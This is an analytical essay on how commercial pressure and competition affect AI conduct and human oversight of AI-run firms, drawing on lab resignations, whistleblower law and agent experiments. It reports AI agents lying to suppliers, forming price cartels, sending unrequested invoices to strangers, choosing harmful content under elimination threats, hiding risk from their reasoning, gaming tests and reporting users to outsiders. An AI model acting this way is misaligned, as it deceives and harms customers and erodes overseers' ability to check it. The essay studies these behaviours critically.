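In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. The agency alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The 2020 law was supposed to protect refusals like the colleague's, but the fine is much less than the price of a single jet. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025, after the company and the government had reached a new $1.1 billion agreement. Boeing delivered 600 planes that year, the most since 2018, and entered 2026 with permission to build 737s at a rate of 42 a month.

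### Resignations from AI companies

Researchers at AI companies have more bargaining power than factory workers because few people can do their jobs and rivals compete to hire them. Some have used that power to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post.

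According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but stayed.

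*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the same dilemma among safety researchers, who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. It also says that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety. People who quit in protest are a self-selected group, but Hubinger's agreement makes it harder to dismiss their account as complaints from a few disgruntled people.

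David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in October after three and a half years. He said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that releasing products and fixing problems afterward guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

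The effect of such departures depends heavily on timing, and seems greatest when the public already has a reason to believe the warning. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026), but little followed. After Coxon's resignation, dozens of politicians called for new AI safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the difference largely to events between the two resignations, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

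Development continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Whether careful people should leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of getting the next model out more easily. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which gave him an interest in the matter.

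One objection to quitting in protest is that it removes the employees most likely to argue for caution. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers would press for a delay after a worrying test. If 100 of them quit and the company replaces them with typical recruits, a fifth of whom are equally careful, it will have 120 such researchers. It will have two-fifths fewer internal critics and work almost as fast as before.

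Alexander (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He supports a global pause but thinks it may well fail. If it does, he wants the most safety-conscious companies to be ahead and have good safety teams, so that they can spend their lead on research before releasing anything dangerous. Telling all careful employees to quit, whatever their role, would damage that fallback.

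Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that moderate forms of stopping and speaking out could help both plans. Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback is in practice the ordinary race, because each company believes it is the good one and must therefore hurry.

How strong the objection is depends largely on the employee's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure didn't shrink a safety team. Benton left a safety team but joined METR, one of the outside evaluators described earlier. The objection is strongest when a safety researcher leaves quietly for another industry. Buterin's point is harder to answer, because an employee who stays to help the company use its lead wisely has no power to make it do so.

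### Law for AI whistleblowers

Staff who stay and report problems need protection, and until recently leaving was no safer. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that had let it threaten to take away former employees' shares if they criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the terms, though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth by refusing.

| Jurisdiction | Protection |
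|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the state's AI law; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
| European Union, from August 2026 | General whistleblower protection extends to breaches of the AI Act; the European Commission opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025 |
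| United States Congress, bill introduced in May 2025 | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of AI dangers and security weaknesses even where no law had been broken |

California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Those employees are protected when they report to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not necessarily when they report to an independent expert.

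Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). A company has good reasons to protect secrets that could help a rival or a hacker. But the law directs employees to officials who may understand the danger less well than the experts it leaves out.

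### When AI systems replace the staff

If software does the work, an owner no longer has to persuade a mechanic or an accountant to cut corners. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent chose full honesty. Setting a goal allowed them to profit from false reports without lying themselves or explicitly asking the machine to lie.

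Other participants wrote instructions for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often, but most of the models carried out fully dishonest instructions 60 to 95 percent of the time, compared with roughly 25 to 40 percent for human agents. Warnings added to the instructions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warnings explicitly forbade cheating in that particular task.

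The models were from 2023 and 2024, and developers have trained later ones differently. The stakes were also small, and an employee with a mortgage might obey a manager more readily than an online participant obeys a stranger. The gap between people and models may therefore be narrower in a real firm, though there is no evidence from the experiments that it would disappear.

Replacing staff with AI models also reduces the number of independent decisions about whether to take part in wrongdoing. If ten employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing to take part, the chance that at least one refuses is 89 percent. Ten copies of one model given the same instructions will tend to decide alike, so the chance of at least one refusal could stay close to 20 percent. The owner can also reword the request until the model complies, and the model may not remember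 refusing earlier.

### Models that refuse or report

Some AI models have gone beyond refusing and reported misconduct. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators or journalists about serious wrongdoing by its user, such as falsified drug-trial data, when it had email access and was told to act boldly. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several developers' models in staged cases of misconduct. How often models reported it varied widely between model families. They did so more often when the instructions encouraged moral behavior, and less often when the task was more complex or came with a detailed workflow and more tools.

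A company that wanted to keep a model from reporting wrongdoing could therefore do so partly by giving it a busy, well-defined job, which most companies would do anyway. The tested models might also behave differently outside a test, where the evidence is messier.

The argument for building refusal into AI models is that it would restore a check that is lost when automation replaces people who could refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, makes this argument about illegitimate seizures of power, which have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. It says Claude should refuse to help, as those people might have done. Retaliation should also deter a model less than a person, because a model has no career to lose.

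Reporting to outsiders is harder to defend than refusing to do the work. Suppose an AI model reads 100,000 documents a year, of which 100 reveal real fraud. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will make about 1,090 reports, and 999 of them will accuse innocent people. A rival could also plant forged evidence to trigger an investigation. And a model that acts against its operator whenever it is confident is harder to correct when it is wrong. For reasons like these, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to decline work it objects to and, for now, to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing almost entirely.

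A mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken accusation, because the operator can explain, appeal to the developer or do the work another way. Refusal is therefore the better behavior to build in first. But a firm can usually choose its model, just as New York drivers choose their inspection station, and a developer whose model refuses too often may lose customers to one whose model complies. A legal minimum for all developers would reduce that pressure, but firms could still avoid it by running modified open-weight models on their own computers.

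Models could also report suspected wrongdoing to a designated person inside the firm, who could check the evidence before taking the matter further. But Boeing's managers received internal warnings and kept the production line running. In a firm with almost no staff, the designated person may be the owner who ordered the wrongdoing.

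## Experiments with AI agents under commercial pressure

A firm that uses AI models for sales and purchasing may get dishonest behavior without asking for it, because it can train a model on whatever customers respond to, or tell it to make money without saying how. Researchers have therefore asked whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest, and whether a model without such training breaks rules when its operator tells it to earn money or threatens to shut it out. In the delegation experiments described earlier, by contrast, models carried out dishonest instructions that people had written.

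### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for congressional candidates and post about the news. Each model wrote competing messages from the same product description, biography or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who chose between the messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

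Each model then wrote messages about new products, candidates and articles (1,024 of each), and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked them for false or harmful content. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
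| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but several started so low that small increases look large as percentages. Llama's 14 percent increase in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked every message three times, and Llama's increase came entirely from one of those checks. In the other two, its rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training.

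The near-tripling of Qwen's social-media disinformation is much better supported, because all three checks gave almost the same increase. Some of the errors were small. For example, the trained model's post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. Training for popularity does not always make a model less truthful, however. The same training reduced Llama's disinformation by more than a quarter, from a starting rate almost five times as high as Qwen's.

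The paper's abstract also makes the link between competitive gains and deception look closer than its tables do. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became 40 to 57 percent more likely to misrepresent the product, depending on the training method, but won at most 50.5 percent of contests against the untrained model's pitches, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no advantage in sales.

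Changing the simulated audience changed some of the results. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The persuasion therefore worked on people too, though the test doesn't show that buyers rewarded the false claims. Real customers who receive a phone case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, but simulated customers could not.

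The experiment did not test a less competitive condition for comparison. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way, so the results are more about pursuing sales than about competing with other sellers. They do suggest that a minimum standard could be set at the services used to train models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election task through its service, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

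### A threat of elimination

The second question concerns models as their developers released them. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models play investors who post memes and earn points called karma. For each of 98 real events, the model read a news article and a discussion, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The prompt included a warning that moderators might remove these.

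In the high-pressure condition, an agent had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation, and it was blamed in the prompt for falling behind. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The table shows results for five of the models and for a tournament in which all ten played at once.

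| Model | Harmful choices, low pressure | Harmful choices, threat of elimination | Harmful choices, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 31% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 90% | 88% |
| Average of all ten | 43% | 58% | 46% |

A follow-up experiment tested the parts of the pressure separately on three of the models. Telling them to maximize karma aggressively did not increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent. The increase therefore came from the threat of failure rather than the instruction to be greedy, although the estimates are imprecise and a moderate effect of greed would also fit the data.

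Moderators removed 30 percent of harmful memes and deducted karma, so the best harmful meme for an event earned an average of 2,854 karma, compared with 5,425 for the best harmless one. When the harmful meme stayed up, it earned about 5,700. The agents did not know these payoffs, and they had probably learned from human writing that provocative posts are popular. A desperate agent that did know them might still gamble on the slightly higher figure, much as the shareholders of a nearly bankrupt airline might gamble on cheaper maintenance.

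The category of harmful memes was also broad. Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of these choices by hand and judged 228 merely edgy. Low-pressure rates of 30 to 40 percent are therefore less alarming than they seem, though a broad category doesn't explain why the rates rose under pressure.

A supervisor reading the agents' reasoning would have had less warning under pressure. GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk before every harmful choice in the low-pressure condition, but before only 43 percent of them under the threat of elimination. Sakib and colleagues measured this by searching for words such as "offensive" and "risky", and the results agreed only moderately with those of other judges. Still, models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when shown them outside the game, but had acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes under pressure in the game.

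The tournament comes closest to testing the effect of rivalry. Agents could see one another's scores and earned less when they chose the same community. They made harmful choices 46 percent of the time on average, close to the 43 percent for agents playing alone under low pressure, and several of the strongest models chose harmful memes less often than they had alone. Rivalry alone therefore seems to have done little to increase harmful choices, though the comparison is rough because the tournament also changed other rules.

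The three models with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. Nine of the ten models would have scored higher if they had replaced their harmful choices with their own typical high-quality, harmless ones. That result depends on moderators catching nearly a third of harmful posts, a much higher detection rate than most firms in the earlier sections faced.

Agents chose harmful memes 63.3 percent of the time just after a removal and 34.5 percent of the time after a round without one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter the agents. But the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, so they count for more in the first figure. A better test was to raise the removal rate from 30 to 50 percent and tell the agents about the change. Harmful choices did not fall, which supports the conclusion.

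### Performance targets at work

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Miles Li and colleagues, examines the problem in ordinary office tasks. Each of its 40 scenarios ties an agent's performance to a numerical target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. One version of each scenario orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only gives it an incentive to. Comparing the two helps distinguish violations committed under orders from those the agent initiates.

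Twelve models broke rules at rates from 1.3 to 71.4 percent, with nine between 30 and 50 percent. The models often recognized the same actions, including the memes, as unethical when the researchers asked about them separately. Models with identical targets behaved very differently, so a developer's choices evidently matter a great deal. ManagerBench, another test that Sakib and colleagues discuss, likewise attributes harmful decisions by AI managers to the models' priorities. In both tests the conflict comes from a target and doesn't require a rival.

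### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives each model more freedom. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The company originally wanted to know how much agents could earn. It became interested in how they earned it after runs with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary of a company talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

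Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September. Each of the three models started with $500 and ran a vending business alone six times. They then competed in four "arena" games with machines at the same location. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

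| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | not in these games | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not in these games | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its own arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
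| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |

Several of the clearest lies came from runs without a competitor, so an instruction to make money was enough to produce them. In one, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The current supplier had refused its request for that price. The new supplier matched the invented quote, so the lie saved 35 cents a can.

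GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so dishonesty was not necessary for success. Lying may still have raised the other models' earnings, because a weaker negotiator could have more to gain from a false quote. Earnings fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in solo runs, where there was nobody to collude with, so the fall does not show that giving up cartels lowers earnings.

### Rivals and cartels

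Competition cut the three new models' balances by 12 to 27 percent compared with their solo runs. Researchers could therefore use Vending-Bench to test Shleifer's argument directly by counting each model's lies per supplier email in both settings, then adding more rival machines at the same location. If falling profits lead to misconduct, the rate of lying should rise with each new rival. The published examples show that the models lied, but they do not compare how often they lied in each setting.

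Cartels are the only misconduct in these simulations that clearly requires rivals. Futurism described Opus 4.6 fixing prices in early 2026. In other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Some agreements did not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in a July contest and soon sold below it.

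Price-fixing is illegal, but it is not corner-cutting in the sense used here, because it raises customers' prices without changing sellers' costs. It also lets sellers avoid the competition that is supposed to cause corner-cutting. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so one kind of misconduct can disappear in a developer's next model while another persists.

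Three machines at one location are also too few to show how a practice spreads through a trade. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes economic simulations generally as small and constrained. It argues that a valid study needs many agents, each with its own goals, interacting over a long period. To learn about selection among firms, researchers would also have to let successful agents expand and unsuccessful ones close.

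### Businesses with real customers

A model that suspects a simulation may treat lying as a move in a game and so behave worse than it would with real people. Or it may behave better because it expects someone to check. The International AI Safety Report found that more models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes both problems more likely. Trials with real customers reduce the first problem, though the agent may still realize that researchers are watching.

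In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's office. The first phase made no profit because Claude's mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The shop was too generous, which is nearly the opposite of cutting corners. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

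By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 customers and $14,000 in total sales (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). An office vending machine faces few competitors, and customers who work with AI may enjoy testing the agent as much as buying from it.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher trial, in which seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Most of the models were idle for more than half the time.

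Qwen 3.8 emailed software project owners to offer audits until its email services blocked it. It then sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices itself. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were legitimate sales. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them advertisements for a résumé service, in some cases about three times a day, according to one recipient. It also sent $81 in unrequested invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled every invoice.

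Real people received these bills, so the trial is better evidence of possible harm than a loss to a simulated supplier. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because each model ran only once, under one instruction, and with no established rival to undercut it. The design also doesn't distinguish the effect of pressure to earn money from that of poor judgment about what counts as a sale.

Andon Labs ran a stricter version of Bottleneck Labs' trial from November 30, with newer models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules required easy refunds and prohibited cold outreach, which had caused most of the trouble in the earlier trial.

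All 15 AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The five Claude businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each, while the Gemini businesses made one sale and lost $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89. When every business loses money, a ranking by profit favors the agent that does least, and an agent that does very little has few chances to cheat anyone. A fair test of conduct would need AI-run businesses that can make a profit honestly, and would then have them compete with a cheaper rival.

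## Whether competition would select AI-run firms that economize on oversight

In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most of the operating decisions. If such firms become profitable, they will compete with one another. One cost they can cut is oversight, which means checks on the AI's work by people or independent systems that can correct or stop it.

When a person does a task for $20, paying a colleague to check some of the work adds little to the cost. If an AI system does the same task for 10 cents, the same checking can double the cost. A firm that drops the checks can charge less and take customers from firms that keep checking, even if no manager becomes less scrupulous. This argument assumes that human checking stays expensive while AI work gets cheap, and that careless firms avoid paying for most of the harm they cause.

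### When review pays for itself

Suppose an AI-run bookkeeping firm spends 10 cents on each task and pays a person $2 to review one task in 20. Review then costs an average of 10 cents per task. Without review, one task in 10,000 contains an error that costs someone $5,000, which averages 50 cents of harm per task. Review cuts the error rate to one in 100,000, which lowers the average harm to 5 cents per task. Spending 10 cents per task on review therefore prevents 45 cents of harm.

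The firm, however, counts only its liability share, the part of the harm it pays for. Review saves the firm money only if that share is above 10/45, or about 22 percent.

| Liability share | Firm's cost per task with review | Firm's cost per task without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5 cents | 15 cents |
| About 22% | 21.1 cents | 21.1 cents |
| 50% | 22.5 cents | 35 cents |
| 100% | 25 cents | 60 cents |

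At a 10 percent share, the careless firm's costs are about a quarter lower and selection favors it, but at 50 percent the careful firm has lower costs. The tenfold fall in errors assumes that reviewers can identify the riskiest tasks, or that finding one fault lets the firm fix it everywhere. A reviewer who chose tasks at random and corrected only those would catch one error in 20.

Dropping review is sometimes sensible. If better AI reduced the unreviewed error rate to one in 100,000, and review reduced it further to one in a million, each review would cost 10 cents but prevent only 4.5 cents of harm on average. A firm that reduces its number of human reviewers is therefore not necessarily cutting corners.

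A firm's assets also limit its liability share. A firm that owns $1,000 can pay at most a fifth of a $5,000 loss, which is below the threshold. AI-run firms may need few assets, and their owners could close one and open another more easily than the owners of chameleon trucking companies do.

### The selection argument since 2023

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and copy those that work best. Software can also go through many generations in the time it takes a person to grow up.

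In a story Hendrycks presents as hypothetical, people check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without finding anything to correct, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". The bookkeeping example shows how this could happen even at a firm that makes costly mistakes. If the firm does 1,000 tasks a month and makes slightly more than one harmful error a year, a person who reviews 50 random tasks each month will find a harmful error about once in 17 years.

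Hendrycks also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because it has more options. But extra options help an agent only if it uses them well, and the most profitable model in the vending-machine simulations never lied. Customers may also prefer to give their bank details to an agent that can't consider stealing from them.

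Ely and Szentes (2024) model a related idea in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms use AI in production, including the production of more AI, so machines that divert resources toward making more machines can displace those that efficiently produce what people want. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, such machines destabilize every efficient outcome, and the only stable outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. No real firm meets that standard of transparency, so the practical question is how long imperfect checks could delay that outcome.

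Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like domesticating animals than like evolution in the wild. Companies can choose obedient AI systems just as breeders chose docile animals, so even ruthless market competition need not favor selfish systems. But Boudry accepts in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and would work as well in computers as in living things.

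Domestication mainly protects the person who selects the animals. A farmer gets rid of a bull that attacks the farmer but may keep one that tramples a neighbor's crops. Likewise, a firm's owner will replace an AI agent that steals from the firm but may keep one whose unchecked work harms strangers. The domestication argument is therefore a stronger reply to the fear that AI systems will turn on their owners than to the claim that competition erodes oversight.

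### An experiment on selection

Most of this debate is theoretical, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether market rules alone can make AI agents careless in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one hard arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

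One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no penalty for errors but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. A third version replaced two agents at random each round. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback.

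| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement could be due to chance. In the market that charged per token, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less lasted longer but made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder.

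This market resembles one with a liability share of zero, and carelessness spread through it even though no agent knew what the market rewarded. But the agents saved on their own working, not on human review. Pilgrim and colleagues also never charged for tokens and errors at the same time, so their results can't show how large a fine would have preserved accuracy. Varying the fine while charging for tokens would test the 22 percent calculation directly.

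### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the scarce part of production. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking it depends on people:

cost of checking = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and *S* is the stock of human experience. A programmer can test a short piece of code in seconds, but a company may not know for years whether its strategy was sound.

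Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a human worker, and check the result when checking fits within their budget for it. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting hidden harm as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share that people can check, and *τ* measures how well the AI systems' aims match what people want. Suppose AI systems do a million tasks, people can check 600,000 of them, and 1 percent of the rest go wrong. Then 4,000 bad results go unnoticed. If AI work grows tenfold and the number of checkers stays the same, 94,000 go unnoticed, more than 23 times as many.

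The supply of people who can check AI work well could shrink. Junior accountants learn to recognize errors by doing routine work that AI may take over. Senior staff also help train AI systems to replace them, because their corrections become data for improving those systems.

In the model, a firm sets its checking budget to minimize the cost of checking plus what it must pay for hidden harm. If it pays nothing for hidden harm, checking only adds to its costs, so the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers in health care, finance and defense, where failures are expensive for the firm, and to do without them where enforcement is weak or the harm is spread thinly. Each firm has a further reason to check too little, because its checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that its rivals can use.

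The logic is sound and matches the bookkeeping example, but the model has no empirical support. Its most pessimistic predictions depend on human time continuing to limit how much firms can check. If AI systems could check one another reliably, that limit would matter much less. Catalini and colleagues think such checking would create false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks may have the same blind spots. That is plausible, but they assume the size of the effect instead of estimating it.

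### Prices and shared risk

Market prices may partly substitute for oversight. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) presents a model in which each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and a task that the owner did not authorize. For example, a coding agent might learn to pass performance tests without producing good software. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the agent's score on the unauthorized task.

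If agents throughout the economy divert capacity in this way, employees have fewer units of useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the next unit more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work.

Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a common disaster, which would destroy part of every firm's income but leave the agents' scores unaffected. An agent stops diverting capacity when

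*m* × *Π*′ = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

On the left, *Π*′ is the profit from another unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep after allowing for disasters. The right side is the gain in score from diverting another unit when the agent already diverts *b*. The constants *ψ* and *b*₀ describe how much the agent values the score. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would destroy half of all income, *m* is 0.95. The agent then counts each dollar of profit as 95 cents but still counts its score in full. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers *m* and encourages more diversion. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

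In an extension of the model, owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the unauthorized task less attractive. If every firm checks more and keeps the same AI capacity, agents do more useful work, firms compete for employees and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of the checks. So extra checking may not make people better off, even though it reduces the risk of disaster.

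People gain if all firms move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. Better-controlled agents produce about as much useful work with slightly less capacity, and they divert less, which makes a disaster less likely. An individual firm has too little reason to do this, because most of the reduction in risk benefits others.

To get a sense of scale, Pinter obtained 12 sets of central estimates from four AI models. Under these estimates, agents would divert about 1 to 7 percent of capacity, and the chance of a common disaster would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The feedback from shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The estimates are educated guesses, and Pinter notes that the low level of diversion is largely an assumption the models supplied.

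The firms in this model are identical, so a careless firm can't undercut a careful one and take its customers. The model shows that prices can restrain AI agents somewhat, but it doesn't show which firms would survive if some checked their agents and others did not.

### Rewards for systems that help people

Selection can also favor good conduct if people reward it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, compare aligned AI systems, which use some of their resources to help people, with self-directed ones, which use all of theirs to copy themselves. A prosperous human population can support self-directed systems as well as aligned ones, so helping people in general gives aligned systems no advantage over their competitors.

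Aligned systems gain an advantage when things go wrong, because systems that share the same technology can fail together and people may choose to restore those that have served them well. In the hypothetical figures below, self-directed systems double in a normal year and aligned ones grow by half. Every fifth year, a shared failure eliminates nine-tenths of the systems that people don't restore, while the number of restored systems stays the same.

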